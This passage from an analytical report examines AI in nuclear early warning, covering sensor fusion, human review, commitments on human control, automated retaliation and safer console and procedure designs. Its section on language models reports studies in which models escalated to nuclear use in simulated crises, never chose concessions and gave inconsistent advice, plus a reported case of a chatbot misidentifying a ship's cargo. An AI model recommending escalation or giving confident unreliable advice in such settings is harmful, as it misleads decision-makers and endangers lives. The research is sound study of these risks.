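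The false alarm of November 1979 suggests a worse problem. Test software caused that alarm, and a program trained on similar simulations would probably have classified it as an attack with high confidence, because the data would have matched its training examples. The officers could reject the alarm because they had direct access to the sensors, and the program would have needed the same access to reject it.

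Testing can't remove this uncertainty. If a program classified 3,000 recorded events without a mistake, engineers could be 95 percent confident that it errs less than about once in 1,000 events, but only for events like those in the recordings. They still wouldn't know how it would respond to a rare reflection or a new kind of computer fault, and most of the serious false alarms on record had a cause that nobody had prepared for.

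### What a single confidence score can hide

A satellite measures the brightness and position of a hot spot, and a radar measures the distance, speed and size of a solid object. Fusion software has to determine whether both sets of measurements come from the same object. It then estimates how much more likely each measurement would be in an attack than in a false alarm, combines those estimates, and shows the officer one confidence score.

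The score may not show whether the satellite and the radar each detected an attack, as the two-sensor rule requires. Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 4 before either sensor reports. If the satellite data and the radar data are each 20 times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm, together they multiply the odds by 400, to 100 to 1, and the screen shows 99 percent.

Now suppose the satellite data seem 8,000 times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm, but the radar detects nothing when it should be able to detect the missiles. If the radar is 20 times as likely to detect nothing in a false alarm as in an attack, its result divides the odds of an attack by 20. Together, the two results again raise the odds by a factor of 400, and the screen again shows 99 percent. The two-sensor rule would confirm an attack only if both sensors had detected it, but an officer who sees only the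 score can't tell whether they did.

The arithmetic is correct if the figure of 8,000 is right, but an unfamiliar reflection could make the software produce such a number by mistake. The two-sensor rule is useful because it requires a second sensor no matter how confident the first seems.

Fusion can also make the sensors less independent before anyone calculates a score. If the software uses the satellite's hot spot to decide which faint radar echoes to keep, the radar will tend to confirm whatever the satellite reported. If the software also mixes in intelligence, as DIU's request proposes, reports of rising tension could increase the score of an ambiguous track. Tension would then be taking the place of sensor evidence, as Blair said it could at NORAD, but this would be harder to notice inside a fused score.

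Still, fusing data from several sensors reduces the effect of noise in any one of them and lets the system keep working if one fails. It can also detect a missile sooner, since two weak signals may be convincing together when neither is alone. Richter and Tom say the two-sensor rule gives up some of these benefits in return for a second, distinct way to identify a missile. They worry that operators who are short of time will rely on a high-confidence combined verdict instead.

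This worry is the basis of Richter and Tom's argument that Chinese interest in fusion could undermine a two-sensor rule. They also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, were concerned mainly with false negatives, or real threats that a system misses. But Richter and Tom say that fusing data does not prove China lacks a two-sensor rule. A command centre could use a fused score and still keep a separate assessment from each kind of sensor.

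They would see signs of such a rule if separate algorithms assessed satellite and radar data, if fused results were only advisory, or if Chinese leaders talked more about false alarms. They find few of these signs in Chinese military writing. This is weak evidence against such a rule, because much of the writing they cite is engineering research, whose authors had little reason to discuss secret launch procedures.

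A fused assessment is also hard to question. Messmer contrasts rule-based programs, whose results people can reproduce, with neural networks, which find patterns in ways people can't easily trace. In Pogrebna and Paul's workshop, some participants said the AI "gave us confidence", while others complained, "we didn't know what it was optimising for".

DIU has tried to anticipate this by asking for transparent reasoning, confidence scores and a record of where the data came from. It also wants results on screen within five seconds of the data arriving, ideally within two. Software might meet both demands, but people would still need time to read the explanation. In the half-minute that Marsh allows NORAD's commander, a person could find out which sensors had reported a missile, but would be very unlikely to work out why a neural network had weighed their data as it did.

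### Who gets the saved minutes?

Even if AI saves time, the reviewer may not get it. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, warns that states may rush to automate and respond faster, which would shorten the time for a decision. There are already signs that militaries prioritize speed. Strategic Command speaks of accelerating decisions, and the Chinese military writing that Richter and Tom review emphasizes reaction speed. DIU wants its software to send results directly to automated command systems as well as to human operators.

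This would not by itself force the president to decide sooner, because the missile's flight time would stay the same. If the warning arrived a minute earlier and the procedure stayed the same, the president would have an extra minute. But planners could use up that minute by adding strike options to the briefing, or by counting on a faster launch when they decide which forces they can leave exposed. To protect the extra minute, someone would have to reserve it for checking the warning.

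AI outside the warning system could also leave the reviewer less time. Shanahan worries about software that could reliably find submarines at sea or mobile missile launchers. A country that no longer trusted those forces to survive an attack would have more reason to fire on warning, and no plausible improvement in processing sensor data would make up for the time it lost. Shanahan concludes that the risks of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

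### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested the third use of AI, advising on a response, more openly than the other two. They have put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries or asked them to advise one. In 2024, one group found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts, and another found that models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models are long out of date, but newer experiments have raised similar concerns.

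In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation and predicted each other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announced intention. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

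Claude reached or passed the rung for using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Some of these cases may have been threats of a larger strike, because such threats ranked above tactical use on the ladder. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule raised less extreme choices to that level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

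GPT-5.2 reached the tactical rung in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. These figures come from only a few games, apparently one of six and eight of eight. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. A deadline in these games was a final turn, after which the losing side could no longer recover, and it didn't give the model less time to think. The result therefore bears more on the fear of losing missiles in their silos than on the shortage of minutes to check a warning.

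Jensen and colleagues used written questions instead of a long game. They tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate a crisis. They varied the country and the wording and gave each version to every model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and no model recommended actual use in even 2 percent of answers.

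The advice was inconsistent. All five runs agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when the country was North Korea and 10 percent when it was the United States, though real differences in strategy might justify some of that gap. Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts for comparison. The fixed options also did not include asking for more information, which would often be the best advice about a doubtful warning.

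Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language of a prompt could affect whether a model launched nuclear weapons. Nine models advised a country in a board game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English rate to 93 percent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, produced a rate of 37 percent. Five other models launched most of the time in every language.

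All three experiments included GPT-5.2, with very different results:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a state in a written crisis | Under 2 percent of answers |
| Payne | Lead a state through a long game | Reached the tactical rung or higher in 64 percent of games |
| Touchent | Advise a player who can launch without risk | 93 to 100 percent of runs, depending on scenario and language |

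Payne's figure isn't directly comparable with the others because a long game offers many chances to escalate. Even so, the figures vary too widely for any of them to be treated as the rate at which the model would recommend nuclear weapons. Touchent's game is especially unlike a launch-on-warning decision, because the opponent could not strike back and no missiles were incoming.

The experiments are more useful as evidence that advice can change for reasons that should be irrelevant, such as the language of the prompt or asking again. Someone with an afternoon could discover this by repeating a question, but a president's adviser with time to ask only once would see a single confident recommendation. Newer models may be more consistent, but anyone wanting to use one would need to test the exact version, with the instructions and documents it would have in service. The tests would also have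 to include the people who receive the advice, since they might defer to it or ignore it.

None of these experiments measured whether a model can tell a true warning from a false one. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a strategy game between language models that included an early-warning signal, but the signal never went off. In all 46 matches with a nuclear launch, the loser had no information that a weapon was in flight, so the game couldn't show how a model would react to an alarm.

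*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a CNN report of a real case of AI advice going wrong, quite different from the simulations. American forces reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East in 2026 because an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying parts related to nuclear weapons. An analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered the error and called off the operation. The story comes from four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the intelligence report "almost started a war".

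If the account is right, the chatbot got a fact wrong, and people planned a response that might have been reasonable if the fact had been true. Shanahan had warned a year earlier that language models used outside the nuclear command system could influence nuclear decisions in this way without leaders knowing. Tests of how readily a model escalates would not detect such an error, because the chatbot did not have to recommend force for people to plan it. Officials had time to find this error before anyone boarded the ship, but they might not find a similar one in an intelligence report that reached an assessment conference while missiles appeared to be on their way.

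## When does a human in the loop stop being meaningful?

Governments have mostly responded to worries about AI and nuclear weapons by promising to keep a human in the loop, so that no weapon fires unless a person approves it. But that person could still approve a launch because of a false warning they had no real chance to check.

### What have states promised?

In a 2022 UN working paper, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" is important for early warning because judging a warning helps inform a president's decision. The paper doesn't mention AI, as Shanahan points out. The State Department put almost the same wording in the first draft of its 2023 declaration on military AI, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

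On November 16, 2024, U.S. President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The affirmation isn't binding, and it doesn't cover judging whether a warning is true.

American law concentrates on the launch itself. Under section 1638 of the defense authorisation act for 2025, a statement of policy reproduced in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws, AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. A crew member who turns a launch key takes a positive action even if the warning was false. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft the section, explains that the policy allows AI in early warning while keeping human judgment over decisions such as nuclear use.

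The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (December 1, 2025) has the broadest scope. It demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies for putting this into practice. Its preamble expresses concern about "shortened action and response windows".

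The UN General Assembly passed the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. But every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against it, according to Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. Such resolutions aren't legally binding, so this one mainly shows what other countries want.

The United States has since renewed its own promise. In its report for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it promises to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decisions. Russia says more vaguely in its report that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (both quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*).

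Stricter rules have been proposed but not adopted. One Senate bill would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to execute a nuclear launch (Congress Docket, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*). Another would require that operators of military AI be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off (U.S. Senate, 2026). On December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted their conference (95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

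| Text | Status | What people must control | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Political promise, which the US renewed in 2026 | Informing and executing decisions | Be involved and in control |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not binding | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Make the decision |
| Section 1638, US law for 2025 | In force as a statement of policy | Carrying out the president's decisions | Take a positive action |
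| UN resolution, 2025 | Not binding, no nuclear-weapon state in favour | The whole command system | Exercise control and oversight |

None of these texts specifies how long the person must have, what they must be able to see, or what should happen if they refuse. Kania's *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (2018) warned that a human who was only "notionally" in the loop was not enough, and noted that the US military had not fully defined the phrase. Governments still have no agreed definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

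### Four tests

Human review is meaningful if it would probably stop a false alarm. That depends partly on the reviewer's skill, but also on the job they have been given, which one can examine with four questions:

- **Time:** Can the reviewer check the warning before the deadline, and not just read it?
- **Evidence:** Can the reviewer see anything that didn't come from the machine that raised the alarm?
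- **Authority:** Can the reviewer refuse, without being punished for an honest mistake?
- **Waiting:** Is the outcome acceptable if the reviewer hasn't decided when the deadline passes?

Whether a reviewer has enough time often depends on whether it is safe to wait. A reviewer who can safely miss a deadline can take as long as the evidence requires.

According to Blair, a *sensor operator* has three minutes for a preliminary assessment, which is enough to look for a fault or telephone someone. The operator's evidence is more limited, because the display usually shows the output of one kind of sensor. Petrov, for example, had no radar data when he made his first judgement.

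Operators have authority over their own reports, but waiting is risky for them because American procedures treat missing a missile as worse than sending a false report. This makes sense if someone later in the process has better evidence, but it makes operators a poor safeguard against doubtful warnings.

AI could make refusal even harder. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out that operators who override a system can expect to be blamed personally if they are wrong, whereas those who follow bad advice can blame the AI. An operator can therefore have full formal authority to override the system and still have good reasons never to use it.

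The *assessing commander* has the best evidence: several kinds of sensor, intelligence, and telephone contact with the sites. That advantage would shrink if software replaced the separate readings with one score. The formal assessment is short, but officers can share what they know while they wait for radar data. For a missile from a silo, this is probably enough to catch most of the errors on record, but for one from a nearby submarine, the deadline may pass before the radar data arrives.

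In the 1980s the commander also had the authority to end the process by declaring that there was no threat. A commander who wasn't sure could avoid deciding under pressure by reporting low confidence. But a low-confidence warning can still reach the president, who is then left with the same problem.

The president has the most authority, since nobody can launch American missiles if the president declines to. But almost all of the president's evidence comes from other people. The president should ask which sensors detected the attack, but has no practical way to check the answer. The time available ranges from several minutes or more for a silo launch to none for some submarine launches.

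Whether a president can wait depends on which forces and command posts would survive an attack. Even when enough of them would survive, a president may feel unable to wait if the officers on the call have spent their careers rehearsing a launch before impact.

| | Sensor operator | Assessing commander | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A few minutes | Usually enough for silo launches, doubtful for submarine launches | The same, but with less to check |
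| Evidence | Mostly one kind of sensor | Several kinds, if software keeps them separate | Only through other people |
| Authority | Over the report | Over the assessment | Over the launch |
| Waiting | A missed missile counts as failure | Can report low confidence | Acceptable if enough forces would survive |

No one in the chain passes all four tests. The commander has the evidence and the president has the authority, so the chain can still stop a false alarm, but only if the commander's doubts reach the president intact. The phrase "high confidence" conveys those doubts poorly because, if Blair is right about NORAD's old formula, it could have meant either that a satellite and a radar had both indicated an attack or that one sensor had done so during a tense week.

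### Two attempts to define meaningful control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human approval. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 contrasted it with merely perfunctory control. Amoroso and colleagues extend the idea to decision-support systems, where a person always makes the final decision but may not have the means to make it well.

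Amoroso and colleagues think people should do three things in any decision to use force: catch the machine's failures, bear responsibility, and make the moral choice. Catching failures matters most for decision support. It requires people to be able to judge whether the AI has interpreted its data correctly, weigh its advice, foresee the likely effects of acting on it, and discard what is wrong. To make this possible, Amoroso and colleagues recommend displays designed for people under stress, clear responsibilities along the chain of command, and training that teaches scepticism as well as procedure.

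They also doubt that AI would give nuclear decision-makers more time. A system with an excellent average record can still be wrong about a particular alarm. It may make mistakes that no person would make, and it often can't show its reasons. Somebody must check each alarm, so the checking could use up the time saved. If software delivers a warning one minute sooner but checking it takes two extra minutes, the reviewer has one minute less to decide.

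This argument is right about opaque systems but doesn't apply to every use of AI. Officers had to check the old computers too, so AI slows them down only if its output is harder to check than that of the system it replaced. That might be true of a neural network that classifies heat signatures. But officers could easily check the output of a program that matches a track to a scheduled test launch and displays the schedule entry.

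Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between time that is inherently scarce, as in nuclear warning, and time that is scarce because commanders demand speed, as Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza. The distinction is not entirely clear, because a missile's arrival is a deadline only for a government that wants to fire before impact. They also suggest building systems that slow down high-stakes decisions, but in nuclear warning this would work only if the government was prepared not to fire before impact.

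*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule when necessary, and it would not apply to systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells, which may have only milliseconds to act.

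The proposed five-second minimum comes mainly from research on drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers can't form even a minimal picture of what is happening. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, then extra time helps less. The upper limit comes from combat studies in which a ten-second delay in updating positions made it much harder to identify friendly forces. The driving research is only a rough guide, because a driver can look at the road, while a weapons operator may have only the machine's display. The proposal also concedes that the Patriot operator who shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had up to ten seconds, and that a five-second minimum wouldn't have fixed the problem.

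A five-second rule would be easy to write into law and to check in a log, but it covers only time. It would be met even if the reviewer had only one screen and a superior who expected a yes. The condition that Amoroso and colleagues propose covers much more of what matters, but an inspector would struggle to determine whether someone's judgement had been well informed.

Neither was written as a procedure for missile warning. A five-second minimum would change nothing there, because even the shortest presidential briefing Blair describes takes 30 seconds. A useful minimum would have to last as long as the checks themselves. If the checks include radar confirmation, that would be three to seven minutes by Marsh's figures, and a submarine attack may not leave that much time.

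### Why one good reviewer isn't enough

Suppose a reviewer passes all four tests and stops 95 percent of serious false alarms. NORAD had six threat assessment conferences in seven years, and the reviewer would still have to be right every time. If mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* false alarms gets through is 1 − *q*ⁿ, where *q* is the share the reviewer stops. For six alarms and *q* = 0.95, that is 26 percent.

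| Share of false alarms stopped | Chance that at least one of 6 gets through | Chance that at least one of 60 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 47 percent | 99.8 percent |
| 95 percent | 26 percent | 95 percent |
| 99 percent | 6 percent | 45 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.6 percent | 6 percent |

At NORAD's old rate, 60 false alarms would take about 70 years to occur. To keep the risk of an error over just six false alarms to 1 percent, the reviewer could let through no more than about one in 600. No experiment on automation bias comes close to showing that people are this reliable, and no country has had enough serious false alarms to find out.

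The best reason to have several reviewers is that a false alarm that gets past one goes to the next and doesn't by itself cause a launch. If two reviewers each stopped 95 percent of false alarms and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss one in 400. The chance of missing at least one of six would fall from 26 percent with one reviewer to 1.5 percent with two. But if the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's mistakes, perhaps because both look at the same display, the chance is still 14 percent. Most of the benefit of a second reviewer therefore comes from a second source of evidence.

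### The cost of rejecting a real warning

A reviewer could stop every false alarm by rejecting every warning, so the share of real warnings rejected matters as well as the share of false alarms stopped. Adding reviewers increases the share of real warnings rejected if any one of them can stop the process. For example, if two reviewers each independently reject 10 percent of real warnings, together they will reject 19 percent.

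Whether more scepticism is worth the additional real warnings rejected depends on the base rate. At NORAD's old rate, there would be about 86 serious false alarms a century. Assume, as before, that there is one real attack in that time. Suppose one reviewer stops 95 percent of false alarms and wrongly rejects 10 percent of real warnings, while a more sceptical reviewer stops 99 percent and rejects 30 percent. Over the century, the more sceptical reviewer would on average let through about 3.4 fewer false alarms and reject 0.2 more real warnings. That reviewer is the better choice unless rejecting a real warning does more than about 17 times as much harm as letting a false one through.

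The same sceptic is harder to justify in a crisis. In the earlier example of a two-week crisis with a 5 percent chance of attack, real warnings are more likely than false ones, and the sceptic is better only if letting a false alarm through does at least seven and a half times as much harm as rejecting a real warning.

Strong scepticism about a warning probably doesn't make sense for an officer deciding whether to alert bomber crews, but it probably does for a president deciding whether to launch if the country has submarines at sea, since retaliation can then wait. So there is a good case for making the last reviewer in the chain the most sceptical.

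### Is a weak check better than none?

A hurried reviewer who stops only half of all false alarms still helps by reducing the number that reach the next person. Even a short delay can help, because sensors may clear, another command post may call, or the predicted time of impact may pass. A short review can also be a good one when the evidence is excellent. In November 1979, officers noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars contradicted the computer's warning.

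These are good reasons to keep a weak check, though not to depend on it. If planners know that a person will look at every alarm, they may accept a less reliable sensor or a faster procedure. A reviewer who stops half of the false alarms gives no net protection if engineers tolerate twice as many because the reviewer is there. The promises to keep a human in the loop carry a similar danger, since a government can use the human to justify automating everything before the decision.

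### Does giving up control make threats more believable?

A government might also weaken human control on purpose. Threatening nuclear war against a country that can retaliate isn't very believable, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch decision to a computer might make the threat more believable in the same way, by making it harder for the government to back down.

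*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

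In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, people who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher, than people who read the other version. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, used a milder description that no longer said a computer would make the final decision. Participants again found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy it wasn't statistically significant.

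In the third experiment, 117 members of Parliament each saw both versions in random order. Their support for defying Putin was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. But they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent either way, and didn't think an accident was significantly more likely with the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates for a new technology, or thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down.

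The results give uneven support to the idea that automation can help a government coerce others. The public found the automated threat more believable, while the politicians were more willing to yield to it without believing it more. Participants were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system, but a real government would have to convince its adversary that the system was switched on and that nobody could override it. That might be the hardest part of making such a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz warn strongly against building such a system.

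Their findings also give little support to hurried human review. An adversary can't see how long an officer spends checking a warning, so a rushed check adds risk without making a threat more believable. Openly removing the officer might make the threat more believable as well as adding risk. At NORAD's old rate of serious false alarms, an automatic system switched on for a two-week crisis would have had about a 3 percent chance of receiving one, with nobody to reject it.

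### How automatic was Perimeter?

The closest real example of automatic nuclear retaliation is a Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which may still be active in some form. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, somebody first had to switch it on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the country's leaders. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to a more junior official in a protected bunker. On this account, a person would still have decided whether to launch, though writers often describe Perimeter as a machine that would have retaliated by itself.

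On this account, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the launch to a person. Its reputation is more dramatic, and even specialists have described it inconsistently. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) wrote in the abstract that the Soviet Union had deployed an automated launch system, but called it "semiautonomous" in the text. The final version also calls it "semi-autonomous", but elsewhere still gives it as an example of an automated nuclear system. "Semi-autonomous" fits the mechanism better.

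Perimeter also differed from launch on warning because it required a nuclear explosion, so sunlight on clouds or a faulty chip in a warning computer could not have set it off. A leader who trusted it to guarantee retaliation might have felt less pressure to fire on a doubtful warning. But a single accidental nuclear explosion that also cut communications could in principle have met both of its conditions.

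The official in the bunker would then have had the authority to refuse, and no exact deadline from an incoming missile. But with the leadership out of contact, they might have had little evidence beyond data from Perimeter's own sensors, and good reason to think that nobody else would retaliate if they did nothing. A system like this could satisfy a literal requirement for a human in the loop, since one person would still have to decide to launch.

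## Which designs keep the power to overrule real?

A military can cheaply fix some of the weaknesses in human review by changing consoles, training and procedures, and it can do so without negotiating with anyone. These changes don't help a reviewer whose deadline passes before the radar data arrives. That reviewer needs forces or orders that allow a later decision, and governments have been much less willing to change those.

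### What the console shows

Software could show a separate assessment from each kind of sensor and offer the fused score only as advice, so that the score doesn't hide a disagreement between sensors. It would also have to make clear when a radar should be able to detect the missile. The radar screen is empty for the first few minutes of a flight from a silo whether or not the attack is real, so an empty screen is evidence against an attack only after that.

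The computer errors of 1979 and 1980 are good evidence for this design, because officers caught them by comparing the warning with the sensors' own reports. But comparing takes time, and an officer may overlook two weak signals that software would have combined. The design also fails if one faulty computer supplies both the warning and the sensor reports.

A backup that bypasses the computer helps people overrule a false warning. Under Strategic Instruction 534-16, the American warning manual, sensor crews report by voice if the data lines or the computers at Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's bunker, stop working. The manual also mentions "walkers", who Hayes thinks are officers moving between consoles to compare readings and resolve discrepancies. These checks are slow and old-fashioned, but they don't rely on the equipment that raised the alarm.

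A military could lose such checks without deciding to. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional American sergeant in 2028 who has always tested alarms against the sensor's settings and raw output. New machine-learning software then makes the raw data inaccessible, and the sergeant has less than two minutes to report. The United States is already replacing much of its actual warning equipment. Kahn and colleagues recommend keeping the design consistent across upgrades and explaining any departures from it to people who know the old system.

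Explaining the software's reasoning may help less than hoped. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which detailed reasoning did little to change how much people relied on an AI, and visual aids risked making them follow it uncritically. Showing the AI's confidence worked better, because people then relied on the AI less when it was wrong. But this requires software that is less confident when it is wrong, and nobody can confirm that for nuclear attacks that have never happened.

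### A base rate beside the alarm

A console could also show how often similar alarms have been false. This would remind an officer that even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms when attacks are very rare.

Choosing the number is difficult. "No alarm of this kind has ever been real" would be true of every nuclear attack warning so far, but it would still be on the screen during a real attack. A single probability would also be misleading, because the same alarm is much more likely to be real in a crisis than in calm times.

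A safer display would show only what engineers can measure, such as how often a particular sensor falsely reports a missile in similar light and weather. The people on the call would then supply their own estimate of the chance of war. Keeping the two apart would make it harder to count international tension twice, once in the software and again in the discussion. There is no public evidence of how warning crews would use such a display.

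### Judging before the machine does

Petrov saw the computer's conclusion before he could form his own. A siren sounded and a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike". Such alerts get an operator's attention, but they can worsen automation bias, as *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes. An alarm could instead sound a tone and show the signal, then reveal the computer's conclusion only after the operator has given a judgement.

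Some evidence suggests that a firm first judgement makes people harder to sway. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions before seeing an AI's answers, and their answers differed from the AI's 206 times. In those cases, people with the lowest confidence in their own answer switched to the AI's 81.8 percent of the time, while those with the highest confidence switched 35.9 percent of the time. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for which answer was right.

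The study was small, and the researchers chose this analysis after collecting the data. Every participant answered first, so the study can't show what difference that makes. Confident operators can also be wrong. An operator who quickly decides that a reflection is a missile may defend that judgement against a computer that has correctly rejected it. Aboard the *Vincennes*, a sailor labelled an airliner an "F-14", and the label stayed in place for minutes.

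The method may be more useful on a conference call, where it would keep one confident person from deciding for everyone. In the regional warning calls that Hayes describes, a unit announces a launch and then polls the others to check that they have heard. For a strategic warning, each command post could record what its own sensors showed before anyone announced a conclusion. This might take ten seconds. There is time for that when a missile is launched from a silo, but not always when it is launched from a submarine.

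### Training with failures

Crews are more likely to question a machine if they have seen it fail. In the simulated nuclear crisis, people whose AI had already made an obvious mistake were much less likely to follow its bad advice. Instructors could build mistakes into training, including subtle ones such as a satellite reporting sunlight as a launch, two screens showing different missile counts, or software fitting a radar track to the wrong object.

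The exercises also need true alarms that look doubtful. Otherwise crews could do well by dismissing every alarm, and would not learn to tell a fault from an attack.

Kahn and colleagues' comparison of the Army and the Navy suggests that training shapes how people use almost identical equipment. The Army's Patriot crews learned to trust the system, while the Navy had several sailors identify each aircraft, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. But the *Vincennes* was an Aegis ship, so a tradition of human judgement did not guarantee that anyone would look at the right number under stress.

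Warnings on a screen are a poor substitute for training. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and updated their software to give inattentive drivers more prominent alerts, but it didn't train the drivers. American regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

Tests should also use realistic crews, because a well-rested crew that expects a trick will probably do better than a crew on duty at four in the morning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on the software.

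### Two presses of a button

In peacetime, American regional warning crews must take two actions to release a missile report. Hayes stresses that this is not a two-person rule. One operator takes both actions, so the procedure prevents a release caused by an accidental press but not one caused by an error of judgment. It takes a second or two, and after enough repetition the operator may make both presses automatically.

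Letting site commanders reduce the requirement to a single action in a crisis or a war removes the safeguard when operators are most hurried and when the people who receive a false report are most likely to believe it. The argument for allowing this is that troops under missile attack need every second, but even a short-range missile usually flies for minutes, so saving one second seems a weak reason.

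If a fault keeps generating false reports, the crew must stop them, if necessary by switching off its own transmission equipment. The crew must also cancel the reports already sent, but a cancellation may miss some recipients. Units may leave the call for more urgent work, and the manual tells crews to expect no reply from some users during real events. Cancellations should therefore go out by every route the alarm took, and someone should keep calling until each recipient has acknowledged.

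Two-action release would be stronger if another person, looking at a different kind of sensor, took the second action. That would be too slow for soldiers running to a shelter, but it would suit the "high confidence" label on a strategic warning, which already depends on more than one sensor.

### Waiting when the evidence conflicts

Procedures have to guard against a launch on a false warning, because equipment can't. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, explains why by comparing such a launch with an unauthorised one. Someone trying to fire a missile without permission would probably take steps in an abnormal order, so engineers can design locks that block the attempt. After a false warning, everyone follows the normal procedure, and the launch system works just as it would in a real attack.

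One remedy is a rule for conflicting evidence. The Navy's 1991 manual had one that favoured firing. If time was short and an aircraft didn't identify itself correctly, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A nuclear rule could favour waiting. If a satellite reported missiles and a radar that should have detected them did not, no officer could call the warning high confidence, and the advice to the president would be to wait. Crews could still move bombers and protect the leadership.

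Requiring the government to wait when its sensors conflict would close a gap in the old American procedure, which let NORAD's commander convene the last conference without radar confirmation if time was running out. But an attacker could try to create a conflict by jamming or destroying a radar. The government would then wait and lose its silos, so the rule is believable only if enough other forces would survive. The rule also can't bind a president who has sole authority to launch, although it can stop officers from presenting a doubtful warning as a certain one.

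### Someone whose job is to doubt

An assessment conference could include a named officer whose only task is to argue that the alarm is false. The officer would check the innocent explanations: a scheduled test, exercise data on a live line, a satellite sensor pointed close to the sun, or different numbers at different command posts.

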